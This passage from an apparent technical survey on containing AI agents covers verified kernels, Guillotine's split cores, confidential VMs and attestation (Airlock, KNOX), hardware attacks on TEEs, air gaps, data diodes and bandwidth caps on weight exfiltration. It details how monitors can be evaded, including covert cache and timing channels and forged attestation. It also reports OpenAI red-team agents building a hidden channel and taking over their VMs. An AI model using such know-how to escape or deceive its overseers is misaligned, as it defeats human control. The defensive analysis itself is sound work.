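This result required changes to how seL4 operates. Its developers added a fixed schedule for switching between partitions (the separated groups of programs), so one agent cannot signal another by changing how long it runs. They also required a configuration that keeps devices from interrupting partitions at unpredictable moments, since the interruptions could carry information.

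The proof covers 8,830 lines of C. It is 27,756 lines long, just over three for each line of code, and took about 51 person-months. Both figures exclude the earlier work to prove the code correct. At the same rate, a kernel of ten million lines would need more than 31 million lines of proof for this property alone. The maintainers also have to re-verify every change to the main version of seL4.

### What the proof assumes

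*HYDRA* (2017) lists the assumptions behind seL4's correctness proof at that time. The proof assumed that the code that starts the kernel was correct, along with some hand-written assembly code that handles entry, exit and direct use of the hardware. It assumed that the hardware behaved as specified and that nobody had tampered with it. It also relied on correct management of the TLB and caches, because a stale TLB entry can leave a withdrawn permission in effect. Finally, it assumed that direct memory access was switched off or trusted, and that programs could not get information from timing.

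The last two assumptions are a problem for an AI server. A GPU needs direct memory access, and an agent may be able to influence what the GPU does. An IOMMU can confine the GPU, but the IOMMU and the program that sets its tables then become part of the trusted computing base. The proof does not show that either is correct.

Even a well-verified kernel can be part of an insecure system. If an administrator gives the agent a capability for the log store, seL4 will correctly let the agent use it. The US National Security Agency published requirements for separation kernels in 2007. It stopped certifying products against them in 2011, reasoning that a conforming kernel did not by itself give enough confidence in the larger system.

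### Why shared parts leak

The MMU determines whether a program may read an address, but not how long the read takes. That depends partly on whether the data is in the cache, a small, fast memory that holds recently used data. A read from the cache may take a few nanoseconds, while a read from main memory may take closer to a hundred.

The cache is much smaller than main memory, so one program's data can push out another's, which slows the second program's next read of that data. Neither program has touched the other's memory, and the MMU has correctly allowed every access, but the delay can give the second program information about the first.

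If the first program reveals this information unintentionally, the leak is a side channel. If it creates the delays on purpose as a signal, the two programs have a covert channel of the kind Lampson described in 1973. Besides caches, Mickens and colleagues list the TLB, the processor's arithmetic circuits and its branch predictors, which guess the next instructions, as sources of leaks. On an ordinary processor, these parts can hold traces of both the hypervisor and the virtual machine it supervises, so information about the hypervisor can leak to the agent.

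OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* (October 2026) describes tests in which agents in separate virtual machines on one host could communicate. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel*, OpenAI had asked the agents to try and usually gave them hints. The tests are therefore evidence that agents can do this, but little evidence of whether they would do so unprompted.

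Most of the channels were slow, which limits leaks of large files more than leaks of short secrets. At one bit per second, an agent could send a 256-bit access key in a little over four minutes, but sending a terabyte of model weights would take about 250,000 years.

### Clearing, dividing and separating

The operating system or hypervisor can clear the caches, TLB and branch predictors before switching the processor from one program to another. The next program then can't detect traces of the last one there, but it runs slowly until the cache fills up again. The clearing also has to take a fixed amount of time, because its length might otherwise reveal how much the previous program had left behind.

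Clearing helps only when programs take turns. Modern processors have several cores (largely independent processing units) that run programs at the same time and often share a large cache. Partitioning gives each program its own part of the cache, so that no program can push out another's data. Each program then has less cache and may run more slowly. The partition also has to cover every other shared resource whose speed depends on load, such as disks and the connection to main memory. Processors may offer controls for only some of these.

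Dedicated machines cost more, but they remove the shared processor and memory, as in Rushby's original proposal. Two agents on separate computers can still affect each other's speed through a shared network or storage system, though there are fewer shared parts to check.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) takes this approach furthest. It proposes purpose-built data centres with strict partitioning and formally verified rules for communication between the partitions. Operators would have to accept fixed software, limited connectivity and restricted physical access, so RAND recommends the design mainly for national security, emergency response and pilot projects. The design is meant to protect models from hostile states rather than to contain the models, though strict partitions could help with both. RAND says that existing technology is sufficient, but it recommends detailed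 design and prototyping as the next steps.

A cheaper option is to separate programs only where a leak between them would do serious harm. Agents working together on one task could share a machine, while their supervisor runs on another. *Guillotine* describes a version of this within a single computer.

### Guillotine's two kinds of core

Mickens and colleagues propose a computer with two kinds of processor core, each with its own caches and main memory. Once the machine has started, model cores run only the model's code, and hypervisor cores run only the program that supervises the model. An ordinary virtual machine relies on the hypervisor's page table to keep the two memories separate. In this design, no bus (a set of wires that carries data) connects a model core to the hypervisor's memory, so the model cannot reach it whatever a page table contains.

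A hypervisor core can use private control buses to pause a model core, examine and change its contents, run it one instruction at a time or switch off its power. While the model core is halted, the hypervisor core can read and write the model's memory through another private bus. The hypervisor can also clear a model core's caches and other internal state, in case the model has hidden information there for later use.

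The hypervisor also locks the model's executable pages, the areas of memory that hold runnable code. The model core's MMU then blocks new executable pages and changes to existing ones, and prevents the model from reading its own code. The circuit can be simple because it only has to record where the permitted code begins and ends, then reject any page-table entry that breaks the rules. Mickens and colleagues want this lock to stop a model from improving itself by adding code while it runs.

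The lock would be less effective against an agent that has an interpreter, a program that reads instructions as ordinary data and carries them out. Python programs usually run this way. If the designers load a Python interpreter before locking the pages, the agent can still write and run new Python programs. If they leave it out, a coding agent has to send its Python programs off the model core to test them.

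### Following one network request

A model core cannot operate a network card directly. It has to use a port, which in *Guillotine* is a capability that the hypervisor grants for one particular device. Suppose the model wants to fetch a document from a database on another computer:

1. The model core writes the details of its request in a small region of memory that it shares with the hypervisor cores.
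2. It then writes to the port's address in that region, which sends an interrupt, a signal that demands attention, to a hypervisor core. A circuit limits the rate of these signals so that the model cannot overwhelm the hypervisor.
3. The hypervisor core reads the request and decides whether it is reasonable. It can log the request and pass it to the misbehaviour detector.
4. If it approves the request, the hypervisor core operates the network card itself and opens an encrypted connection. Its certificate identifies it as a *Guillotine* hypervisor, so the other computer's operators know that a potentially dangerous model is involved.
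5. When the document arrives, the hypervisor core can inspect it before placing it in the shared region and sending an interrupt to the model core, which reads it.

The hypervisor refuses connections from other *Guillotine* hypervisors to prevent models from working together to improve themselves. At one of the design's isolation levels, it closes all of a model's ports but leaves the model cores powered.

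The lack of a bus to the hypervisor's memory is a hardware barrier, but the third step still relies on software to grant permission. If the hypervisor wrongly approves a harmful request, the separate memory will not stop that request.

The hypervisor should copy each request from the shared region into its own memory before checking it, because the model core might otherwise change the request after the check. If suspicious requests take longer to check, the model could also learn what the detector looks for by measuring how long it waits for replies. The hypervisor could make every reply take the same time, but then every request would be as slow as the slowest.

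### What would happen with real GPUs

Mickens and colleagues report no prototype or measurements, and their design needs a new kind of processor. The argument for separate memory is still fairly strong, since a model core can't send requests to memory if no bus connects them. It is much harder to know whether the machine would be fast enough to use.

The main uncertainty is the GPU. Mickens and colleagues say that GPUs typically do most of the computation when a model runs, but in *Guillotine* a GPU is another device behind a port, so every request to it has to go through a hypervisor core. The design also bans the techniques that let virtual machines use devices directly, which exist largely to avoid the delay of going through a hypervisor.

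Suppose a model produces 50 words a second, or one every 20 milliseconds. If each word needs 500 GPU requests, one after another, and the hypervisor adds 20 microseconds to each, every word takes 10 milliseconds longer and the model slows to about 33 words a second. These numbers are illustrative. Grouping the requests would reduce the delay considerably, but the hypervisor would then have to approve a whole group at once, which may be harder to check.

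A model performs much the same sequence of calculations for every word, so the hypervisor could perhaps approve that sequence in advance and let the model supply only the data. This would work better for a model that answers questions than for an agent that writes its own GPU programs.

The design also does not specify which memory the GPU can access. Mickens and colleagues describe the buses between the processor cores and memory in detail, but not the GPU's. If the GPU could access the hypervisor's memory directly, it would provide a way around the separation. To prevent this, it would need either an IOMMU or a connection only to the model's memory.

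Drivers are another difficulty. Mickens and colleagues want the hypervisor to be formally verified, and cite seL4 as evidence that this is possible. They expect it to be simpler than an ordinary hypervisor because it does not have to divide cores and memory among several guests or emulate devices for them. But the hypervisor cores operate the devices, so they need drivers for the network card and the GPU, and GPU drivers are large and complicated. seL4 keeps its drivers outside the verified kernel, and a practical version of *Guillotine* would probably have to do the same on its hypervisor cores.

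The design also does not fully address leaks between models. It separates each model from the hypervisor, but two models on the same machine could apparently still share the model cores' caches. Preventing them from communicating would require partitioned caches or a separate machine for each model.

Engineers could test part of the idea without making a new chip by running the model's processor code on one ordinary computer and putting the GPU, the network card and the supervisor in another, with a single link between them. This setup would lack the private control buses, and the link would probably be slower than *Guillotine*'s shared memory. It would still show how many GPU requests a real model makes, how many the supervisor can check, and how much the checking slows the model down.

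## Hardware-protected virtual machines and attestation

An ordinary hypervisor controls its virtual machines' memory, so an agent that escapes into the hypervisor can reach a supervisor in another virtual machine on the same computer. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is meant to prevent this. It is a region of a processor whose memory the hardware protects from the rest of the machine, including the operating system. A TEE that holds a whole virtual machine is called a confidential virtual machine.

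Intel's TDX, AMD's SEV-SNP and Arm's CCA use hardware to protect whole virtual machines. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (Forough, Kogias and Haddadi, 2026) compares them with Intel's older SGX, which protects only selected parts of a program. A company can move an existing service into a protected virtual machine without rewriting it, but the trusted computing base is larger because it includes the virtual machine's operating system.

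### Keeping the host out

The host still supplies a confidential virtual machine's memory and schedules its processor time, but no longer controls access to that memory. In Arm's design, trusted firmware called the Realm Management Monitor writes the second page table in place of the hypervisor. On AMD's chips, a separate security processor sets up a table of access rights for every page of memory. The hardware blocks the hypervisor's requests for pages that belong to a protected machine.

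The processor also encrypts the protected machine's memory with keys that the host never holds, and decrypts the data when reading it back from the memory chips.

Protecting the processor alone would leave a model's weights exposed in the GPU's memory. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how NVIDIA extends the protection to the GPU. The GPU starts in a confidential mode and encrypts its link to the processor and any links to other GPUs. It releases the keys for these links only after both the processor and the GPU pass checks.

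### Measurement, signature, verification

A user at a distance cannot see whether a virtual machine is protected. A dishonest host could run an altered copy without any protection and give it the same name. Attestation addresses this with a signed hardware report of which software was loaded into the protected region. It has three steps:

1. **Measurement.** As the machine starts, the firmware computes a hash of its initial contents, such as the kernel and its start-up settings. A hash is a short number calculated from data in such a way that nobody can feasibly find different data with the same hash.
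2. **Signature.** The verifier sends a fresh random number, called a challenge. The hardware or its firmware puts the measurement and the challenge into a report and signs it. On AMD's chips the signing key is unique to each device, and a chain of certificates links it to AMD, according to *Formal Verification of Secure Encrypted Virtualization* (2026).
3. **Verification.** The verifier checks the signature against the manufacturer's certificates and the challenge against the number it sent. It then compares the measurement with one calculated in advance from a copy of the software it trusts.

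In the data-centre example, the operator would send the access keys to the supervisor only after all these checks had passed. If someone had altered one byte of the supervisor's kernel, the measurement would differ and the operator would not send the keys.

### What a valid report leaves open

A matching measurement shows that the expected software started in a protected machine, but it doesn't show that the software is correct. A supervisor with a serious flaw produces the same measurement every time. Abdollahi and colleagues add that attestation cannot prove that an agent is honest or show that its software remains uncompromised.

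This gap is especially wide for an AI agent. If its model runs inside the protected machine, a hash can identify the weights, but nobody can tell from the hash what they will do. If the model runs on another company's servers, the agent's measurement doesn't cover it.

Attestation may also leave the verifier unsure which machine is answering. Researchers led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden studied attested TLS, which combines attestation with an encrypted connection. According to SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026), an attacker can show the client a genuine server's report while diverting the connection to a compromised machine. The team tested seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. Affected products include Meta's Private Processing system for WhatsApp.

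### From keeping a host out to keeping a guest in

Early proposals to use TEEs for AI safety aimed to protect a trusted program from an untrusted host. Future of Life Institute's *Exploration of secure hardware solutions for safe AI deployment* (2023) describes a prototype built with the startup Mithril Security, in which the owner of a model leases it to a borrower. The model runs on the borrower's computer inside an Intel SGX region, so the borrower can use it but cannot read the weights. The owner also gets reliable usage figures and an off switch that the borrower cannot remove. The developers said the prototype was not necessarily ready to deploy, because it ran on ordinary processors and some hardware attacks still needed mitigation.

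A confidential virtual machine protects the software inside it from the host. It does little to contain an agent, because it normally reaches the network and disk through memory it shares with the host, and the agent can write anything to that memory.

The protection can make supervision harder. The hypervisor in *Guillotine* halts a model and examines its memory, which an ordinary host cannot do to a confidential virtual machine. Hardware protection therefore helps containment mainly when it covers the supervisor and something else restricts the agent's connections.

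### Airlock's two protected machines

*Airlock*, by Abdollahi and colleagues at Imperial College London and Microsoft, modifies the Realm Management Monitor so that the agent's and the supervisor's confidential virtual machines can communicate without the host.

Each machine has a policy that identifies the other by its measurement. The monitor checks that the policies agree and that the measurements match. It then makes one region of memory available only to these two machines, removes any memory the agent's machine shared with the host, and prevents it from sharing more. Neither the agent nor the host can change the policy afterwards.

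The agent's network and file devices both use the shared region, and programs in the supervisor's machine operate the other end of each. The agent's files are stored on the supervisor's disk, so the file rules still apply after the agent takes over its own kernel.

### One web request from agent to internet

Suppose the agent wants to fetch a bug report from a website that requires an access key:

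1. The agent asks its operating system to open an encrypted web connection. A helper program called the broker intercepts the call and forwards it to the network device. The agent holds only a fake key.
2. The device's driver writes the message into the shared region. The firmware then signals the supervisor's machine directly, so the host can neither read the message nor forge the signal.
3. The supervisor checks the destination and the type of request against the user's list and refuses anything the list does not allow.
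4. A program beside the supervisor records the connection in Azure Confidential Ledger, an external log that accepts new entries but never changes or removes old ones. The connection has to wait until the log returns a signed receipt.
5. The supervisor opens the connection through its own network card and sends the request with the real key in place of the fake one.
6. The reply returns to the agent through the shared region.

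An agent that controls its own kernel can skip the broker and write false messages into the shared region. This does not get the agent past the third step, because the supervisor treats every message as an untrusted request. The supervisor also accepts no connections from the agent's machine, since it makes the connection to the broker itself.

The website may still reveal the key. For example, if it copies part of the request into its reply, the supervisor could pass the real key to the agent. Abdollahi and colleagues suggest credentials that are harder to reuse, such as ones tied to a particular client.

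File requests are logged less strictly. The supervisor serves them immediately and by default sends their records to the ledger every two seconds. If an attacker takes over the supervisor's machine, the last few seconds of file records can disappear, along with records of unencrypted web requests and address lookups. When nothing is happening, the log adds an entry every ten seconds so that an investigator can tell an idle agent from a log that has stopped.

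### What Airlock costs, and what nobody has tested

No commercial chip with Arm's protection was available, so Abdollahi and colleagues measured speed on a Radxa development board that emulates the protection in software. They treat the results as approximations.

| Measurement | Comparison | Airlock |
|---|---|---|
| Signal and reply between two machines, median | 38.5 microseconds, through the host | 9.9 microseconds |
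| Network-device throughput | Two programs in one virtual machine | 51–70% lower |
| Average agent task, without the external log | 85.7 seconds | 91.4 seconds |
| Average agent task, with the external log | 85.7 seconds | 95.0 seconds |

Signalling is faster than with the more obvious way of connecting two protected machines, but separation still slows an agent down. It reduces throughput, though agents rarely move enough data for this to matter much. In 12 benchmark tasks, each run six times, waiting for the model took up more than 70% of the total time, so tasks took only about 7% longer.

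The external log adds 259 milliseconds to each new encrypted web connection, and a task opens about 15 of them. Together, separation and logging made tasks take about 11% longer. That slowdown seems acceptable for an agent with access to valuable credentials, although Abdollahi and colleagues did not check whether the agents' answers were correct.

The security claims are based on reasoning about the design, and the experiments measured only speed. Having an AI agent attack the prototype would reveal mistakes in the supervisor's software but little about the chips, because the prototype's board uses software to perform the functions of the missing circuits.

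The supervisor's machine also runs Linux, which is far too large to meet Anderson's standard. By default, its kernel processes the agent's network messages itself because this is faster, so a flaw in that part of Linux could give the agent control of the supervisor. The agent can still reach much less of this kernel than if the two shared a kernel. But the hardware cannot protect the supervisor if its kernel mishandles a message that the supervisor was supposed to receive.

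### KNOX and the language model as judge

*KNOX* (Duddu, Caulfield and He, 2026) uses trusted execution environments (TEEs) to let regulators check an agent's behaviour without seeing the model's weights. The prototype runs on an Intel processor with TDX and an NVIDIA H100 GPU.

Before any outside text reaches the system, a planning model reads the user's request and writes an ordered list of the tool calls it should require. A second model, the executor, then carries out the task, and a monitor compares each action with the list.

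Three of the monitor's checks are fixed rules. The monitor compares hashes to check that each tool call, including its parameters, exactly matches the next entry on the list. Requests to the operating system must be on a permitted list. The monitor stops the executor if a timeout expires, the executor exceeds a resource limit, or someone sends a stop signal.

The fourth check is whether disclosing personal data complies with European data-protection law (GDPR) or American health-privacy law (HIPAA). A fixed comparison cannot determine this, so a language model, Qwen3.5-9B, judges compliance.

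The fixed rules made no errors in tests with simulated tools, as expected of exact comparisons. However, the monitor cannot observe what a tool does internally. It stopped only 48% of the forbidden operating-system requests made inside tools, and filters in the Linux kernel had to block the rest.

The judge was less reliable. It allowed between 90% and 96% of lawful disclosures, depending on which of three models was the executor. It blocked every unlawful disclosure by two of the models but only 81.8% of those by Gemma-3-12B.

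The fixed rules still depend partly on a learned model, because the planner writes the list they enforce. If the plan contains a harmful step, the monitor will permit it. Exact matching also blocks sensible changes to the plan. Duddu and colleagues accept this because they want evidence for regulators, who could require the share of blocked actions to stay below a threshold.

The evidence takes the form of a chain of hashes. If m<sub>i</sub> is the hash of record i, the chain value after that record is

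c<sub>i</sub> = H(c<sub>i−1</sub> ‖ i ‖ m<sub>i</sub>),

where H is the hash function and ‖ means joining the numbers together. Removing, changing or reordering a record changes the last value. KNOX puts that value in a single hardware report, which a regulator can check offline.

Duddu and colleagues report an overhead of under 1% for building the record, making the fixed comparisons, hashing, and producing and signing the attestation. This figure excludes the time the judge takes to reach a verdict, a one-time hash of the weights, and the overhead of running the models inside protected hardware, which was below 7% in earlier benchmarks. The percentage is small partly because the models are slow. The added work takes tens of milliseconds, while the tasks take from a few seconds to several minutes.

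| | Airlock | KNOX |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed attacker | The agent, its kernel and the host | The host, and outsiders who plant instructions in what the agent reads |
| Location of the monitor | Its own protected machine | The same protected machine as the agent |
| Fixed rules | Network destinations, files and use of credentials | Expected tool calls, operating-system requests and stopping |
| Language model as judge | None | Compliance with privacy law |
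| Hardware tested | A board emulating Arm CCA | Intel TDX and an NVIDIA H100 |

KNOX is a much weaker barrier against the agent itself because the monitor and the records are both inside the region that TDX protects. An executor that took over the kernel could tamper with them, and TDX would not prevent it. OpenAI's agents took over the virtual machines around their containers in July 2026.

Duddu and colleagues suggest that KNOX could contain such agents by blocking their network requests in the kernel. This protection would fail if the kernel were compromised. The hardware report covers only the software loaded at launch, so it cannot by itself confirm that the filters for a particular task were installed. Duddu and colleagues leave this second problem to future work.

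### Timing, interruption and the chip maker

Memory protection does not stop leaks through caches and other shared hardware. In Airlock, the agent's virtual machine must also involve the host when it reads certain device settings, so the agent could signal to a colluding host through the values or timing of those requests. Duddu and colleagues cite research that recovered the structure of an agent's task and its tool calls from timing alone.

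A TEE also cannot force the host to run it, and Abdollahi and colleagues exclude such denial of service from their guarantees. It does limited harm to containment, because an operator who controls the host can halt the agent the same way. If the host stops the supervisor's machine, the agent loses its only permitted route to the network and its files.

A verifier has to place a lot of trust in the chip maker. It accepts any report signed with a key that the manufacturer has certified, and it depends on the manufacturer's firmware working correctly. *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (2026) describes five vulnerabilities in Intel's trusted software, one of which let a malicious hypervisor take over a protected virtual machine completely. Intel distributed fixes between September and December 2025 and gave verifiers a way to check whether a machine has them.

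AMD's protection had a comparable failure. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that a team at ETH Zurich found a way for a malicious host to read and change protected memory without physical access to the machine. The host could also forge attestation reports. The flaw involved motherboard firmware, which AMD's security model treats as untrusted. AMD has issued firmware updates.

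An agent that had taken over a host might be able to use these flaws against its supervisor. Updates can fix the known flaws, but a valid attestation report from an unpatched machine may be worthless.

### Attackers with physical access

Updates do not solve the problems that arise when an attacker can attach a device to the server's memory. *TEE.fail* (Chuang, Seto and colleagues, 2026) summarises an attack, disclosed in October 2025, that reads the encrypted traffic between memory and processor. Current server chips always encrypt the same data at the same address identically, so patterns in the traffic can reveal secrets. The equipment cost under $1,000, whereas earlier work had put the price of such a set-up at about $170,000.

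The team extracted an attestation key from a fully updated Intel machine. With that key, they could sign false reports on any computer and run GPU work without protection while still passing NVIDIA's attestation.

*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) showed that an attacker can also make a protected machine use out-of-date memory. The encryption keeps data secret but does not show whether it is current, so old data still decrypts normally. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* lists this kind of replay among the tampering that the hardware detects, but *DDRop* shows that an attacker with physical access can get around that protection. The researchers used the attack to forge attestation reports on Intel TDX. SC Media's *DDRop attack bypasses Intel and AMD confidential computing defenses* reports that the effect on AMD's chips is more limited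 and that the device used in the attack costs under $200.

The weakness comes partly from Intel's decision to support more encrypted memory. *TEE Anchor* (2026) explains that Intel's earlier protection for personal computers varied the encryption with every write and resisted attacks that rely on repeated patterns. Chuang and colleagues say that Intel gave this up when it raised the supported amount of encrypted memory from 512 megabytes to a terabyte. Intel has told them that it cannot change the encryption on existing processors with an update. Neither Intel nor AMD promises that its products will resist physical attacks, and Intel (2025) repeated this position after the TEE.fail disclosure.

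The danger is fairly small for an agent in a guarded data centre, because the agent can't install a circuit board and staff can keep out people who might. Airlock's separation of agent and supervisor is therefore largely unaffected as long as the operator is trustworthy and the building is secure.

The findings are much more serious when the company being inspected owns the hardware, as it might if it used KNOX to satisfy a regulator. Duddu and colleagues exclude physical attacks and say that KNOX's security properties would apply once manufacturers have built defences. Until then, a regulator cannot rely on a valid signature alone, because a key stolen from one machine can sign a report for another. Chuang and colleagues recommend checking that the processor is in a secure location, or accepting reports only from specific processors known to be in one.

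## Air gaps, one-way links and capacity-limited links

In the *Airlock* design, the agent's permitted requests still reach the internet through the supervisor's network card, so one mistake in the supervisor can let data out. Controllers can limit the damage by removing the connection, restricting it to one direction, or making it too slow to carry anything large in a useful time.

### Why air gaps are rarely complete

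An air gap is the absence of any network connection, wired or wireless, between a computer or network and the outside. Most air-gapped machines still need things from outside, such as security updates that fix known software flaws. A coding agent also needs packages and new tasks. People usually carry these in on USB drives or disks, which can also bring in malicious software and take data out. The Stuxnet worm, discovered in 2010, reached an Iranian nuclear site on a USB drive. Carrying a 20-terabyte drive out of the building in an hour moves data as fast as a link of about 44 gigabits per second.

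Maintenance can accidentally reconnect an isolated machine to a network. A technician may plug in a laptop that was online that morning, or a supplier may ask for a remote connection to the cooling equipment. Many computers also come with radio parts that can join a nearby network. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a preliminary draft on protecting AI models from the most capable states, bans wireless devices from protected areas and requires staff to remove or disable the radio parts in all other equipment. Removal is safer because a program may be able to switch a disabled part back on.

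The term "air gap" can be misleading. The draft describes its network as air-gapped, and the network has no connection to outside networks, but its traffic may travel long distances between offices and data centres in different cities. Two encryption devices from different suppliers protect each of these links, so the isolation depends on the devices working. Thiergart and colleagues leave open whether long-distance links can be secured against a hostile state.

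Incoming data is another risk because it can contain hidden instructions or examples meant to corrupt a model's training. The draft requires staff to hold all outside data in an isolated area until it has passed automated checks and human review. It acknowledges that the best current detection methods are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

### Signals without a network

Researchers have shown that computers with no network connection can still send signals through sound, light, heat or radio waves. These are covert channels in Lampson's sense.

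The main countermeasures are to keep phones and other possible receivers away from the machines, put the machines in metal enclosures that block radio waves, and remove speakers, microphones and cameras. Thiergart and colleagues call for shielded racks around the systems that hold the most sensitive models but have not settled how strong the shielding must be.

An AI system can send data out this way only if a nearby device is receiving it, such as a compromised phone or a receiver that an accomplice has planted. In a guarded building, a forgotten cable or a careless USB transfer is probably the greater danger.

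### How a data diode works

An ordinary fibre-optic connection has two paths. At each end, a transmitter turns electrical signals into pulses of light, and a receiver turns incoming pulses back into electrical signals. One path carries light from computer A's transmitter to computer B's receiver, and the other carries light from B to A.

A data diode has a path from A to B but none back. B's receiver can detect light but cannot send data, so no software on B can reply over the link. A firewall that allows traffic in only one direction is weaker because it relies on software to enforce that restriction.

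In *Implementing Data Diodes Using Commodity Hardware and Open Source Software*, Story and den Besten (2026) built a data diode from two converters that join copper network cables to optical fibre. The sending converter worked only if its own receiver detected light, so they added a splitter that sent some of the light back to the sender and the rest to the other converter. They left the other converter's transmitter unconnected and covered it with tape.

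The parts cost about $70, while commercial diodes can cost more than $100,000. The cheap version needs a secure room, because anyone who can reach the converters can add the missing fibre.

For their experiments, Story and den Besten also connected the two computers with an ordinary network cable so that one could control the other. This did not affect the measurements, but in real use such a cable would make the diode pointless.

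### Sending data without acknowledgements

In most internet traffic, the receiver acknowledges what has arrived and the sender resends anything missing. A diode blocks these acknowledgements, so the sender cannot detect when a packet (a small block of data) is lost.

Story and den Besten sent terabytes of data through their diode to find out why packets disappear. In their Linux tests, 99.99% of the lost packets reached the receiving computer but arrived when its buffer was full. The operating system keeps packets in this buffer until a program collects them. The buffer held 213 kilobytes by default, which a one-gigabit-per-second link fills in under two milliseconds. If the program paused for longer than that to write out data, the computer discarded the packets that arrived after the buffer filled, so losses tended to come in clusters.

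They then tested netcat, a common tool for moving data between computers, which has no protection against such losses. Only 93.89% of 10,000 transfers succeeded. Each transfer was one gigabit, or 125 megabytes, and failed if a single packet was lost.

The first fix is to make the receiving program faster, for example by having one part collect packets while another writes them out. Sending more slowly does not always help. In a simple test program where one part did both jobs, 99.61% of transfers succeeded at full speed but only 32.62% succeeded at 500 megabits per second.

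The second repair is to send extra data. Story and den Besten's program, pydiode, sends every group of 100 packets twice. The two copies of a packet are 100 packets apart, so a short cluster of losses is unlikely to remove both. The program also sends a hash of the whole transfer, which lets the receiver detect any remaining error. Two other programs, lidi and UDPcast, use error correction instead. They calculate extra packets from the data, and the receiver can use these to reconstruct a limited number of missing ones.

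| Program on Linux | Extra data | Transfers that succeeded | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| netcat | None | 93.89% | 2.07 s |
| pydiode, full speed | None | 99.62% | 1.21 s |
| pydiode, full speed | Every packet sent twice | 100% | 2.35 s |
| lidi | 2% | 99.29% | 1.11 s |
| lidi | 50% | 100% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, full speed | None | 78.79% | 1.61 s |
| UDPcast, 750 Mbit/s | 25% | 100% | 3.98 s |

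These results show that cheap parts can be reliable, but even after 10,000 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. A controller that receives logs through a diode should therefore number the records, so it can at least see when one is missing. The tests also don't show whether expensive diodes are more reliable, because their makers publish no figures.

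The software does not affect the direction of the link, but a flaw in the receiving program could let a malicious sender take over the receiving computer. Anderson's preference for small, checkable programs therefore also applies here. According to Story and den Besten, pydiode has 1,887 lines of code, while lidi has 3,592 and depends on another 887,355 lines written by others.

### Which way should the diode point?

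The Bell-LaPadula model, from the 1970s, protects confidentiality by forbidding information to flow from a more secret system to a less secret one. The Biba model, from the same decade, protects the integrity of a system and its data, meaning that nobody can corrupt them, by forbidding information to flow from a less trusted system to a more trusted one. Each model forbids flow in one direction, so a data diode can enforce either.

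If the diode lets data only into an AI system, the confidentiality rule applies. The model's weights can't leave through the link even if the AI system or an attacker controls every computer on the inside, and the AI system can't use the link to attack anyone outside. But the incoming data may still be harmful, and the AI system can still damage whatever is on its side.

A diode that only lets data into the AI system also stops the system's work from getting out. The operators need another way to collect that work, such as a person reading a screen or carrying a disk, and that route becomes the most likely place for a leak.

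If the diode only lets data out, the integrity rule applies, and outsiders cannot use the link to send the AI system instructions or malicious software. Operators of nuclear plants and other critical machinery use this arrangement to publish readings without letting attackers in. The arrangement does much less to contain an AI system, which could send out its own weights or anything else it can read. The system would find it harder to break into other computers without receiving replies, but it could still cause harm with messages that need no reply.

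The same reasoning applies to links between an AI system and its controllers:

| Permitted direction | What the diode protects | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Outside to AI system | The weights, and computers outside | Harmful input and damage on the inside |
| AI system to outside | The AI system from outside commands | Leaks of anything the AI system can read |
| AI system to log store | The log store's contents from being read | False records, floods of data and flaws in the receiving program |
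| Controller to AI system | The controller from attack over the link | No confirmation that the AI system obeyed |

A diode leading to a log store is useful, but it violates the integrity rule because data flows from the less trusted AI system to the more trusted log. Old records are safe only if the receiving program adds new entries and never treats incoming data as a command to change or delete earlier ones. If the AI system can take over that program, the diode will not protect the log.

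Some products pair two diodes pointing in opposite directions so that people can use ordinary web services through them. This restores two-way communication, so security depends mostly on the programs that inspect the traffic.

The US Naval Research Laboratory's Network Pump sends data in one direction but allows acknowledgements back. This makes transfers more reliable, but an attacker who controls both sides can hide a message in the timing of the acknowledgements.

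### Limiting how fast data can leave

An AI system that answers questions for users needs a two-way link. Its controllers can still limit how much data leaves, because a model's weights are much larger than its answers. The time needed to copy the weights out is

time = size ÷ rate.

Sending one terabyte (8 trillion bits) over a one-megabit-per-second link takes 8 million seconds, or about 93 days. During that time, staff may notice the transfer and stop it.

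Software can limit how fast data leaves a system. A hardware limit is stronger because all outgoing data must pass through a component that cannot run faster than the limit, whatever the computers on either side do.

Thiergart and colleagues apply the cap to "weight enclaves", isolated groups of machines within the larger air-gapped network that hold the most sensitive models. They want the cap to hold even if every other defence fails and nobody notices the theft. Their main assumption is that the weights are much larger than the outputs people need.

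This assumption is weaker for a popular service. Suppose a model answers 10,000 people at once, sending each 100 tokens (short pieces of text) per second. At 16 bits per token, the answers need 16 megabits per second. A link with that capacity could carry the terabyte in about six days. The AI system might have to leave most of the capacity to real users to avoid being noticed, but it could still finish in 58 days using a tenth of it.

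The cap works much better for a model with few users. With 100 streams instead of 10,000, the link needs only 0.16 megabits per second, and the terabyte would take about 19 months to transfer. This suits the draft's main use case, a company whose most capable models do research internally.

The draft suggests several ways to reduce the outgoing data further. Machines inside the enclave can delete the model's reasoning and send only the answer, or combine many results into one. The most capable model can also send a short plan for a weaker model to carry out outside the enclave.

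Training one model across several sites is harder, because the sites normally exchange large amounts of data. Under the draft, any data above the cap has to travel between enclaves on encrypted disks. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this might make such training infeasible. Staff also have to control the disks carefully, since each can carry far more data than the capped link.

### Limits on the total

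A cap on the total data leaving a data centre can prevent a theft that a cap on the rate would only delay. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains that if only 10 gigabytes ever leave, nobody can have stolen more than 10 gigabytes over the network. However, honest users also consume the allowance, so a busy service would eventually have to stop or raise the limit.

In a report on securing model weights, RAND (2024) suggested keeping the total output from some research machines below 1% of the weights' size per year. One of its examples is a link limited to 400 kilobytes per hour, which would take about 285 years to carry a terabyte. RAND describes this rate as roughly 100 bits per second, but it is about 890 bits (111 bytes) per second.

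Another of RAND's examples is less strict, giving each approved researcher one gigabyte of output per month, with a limit of perhaps 50 accounts. Someone who controlled all 50 could copy a terabyte in 20 months, far more than 1% per year. The total allowance therefore matters more than the limit on any one person.

### Compression can help both sides

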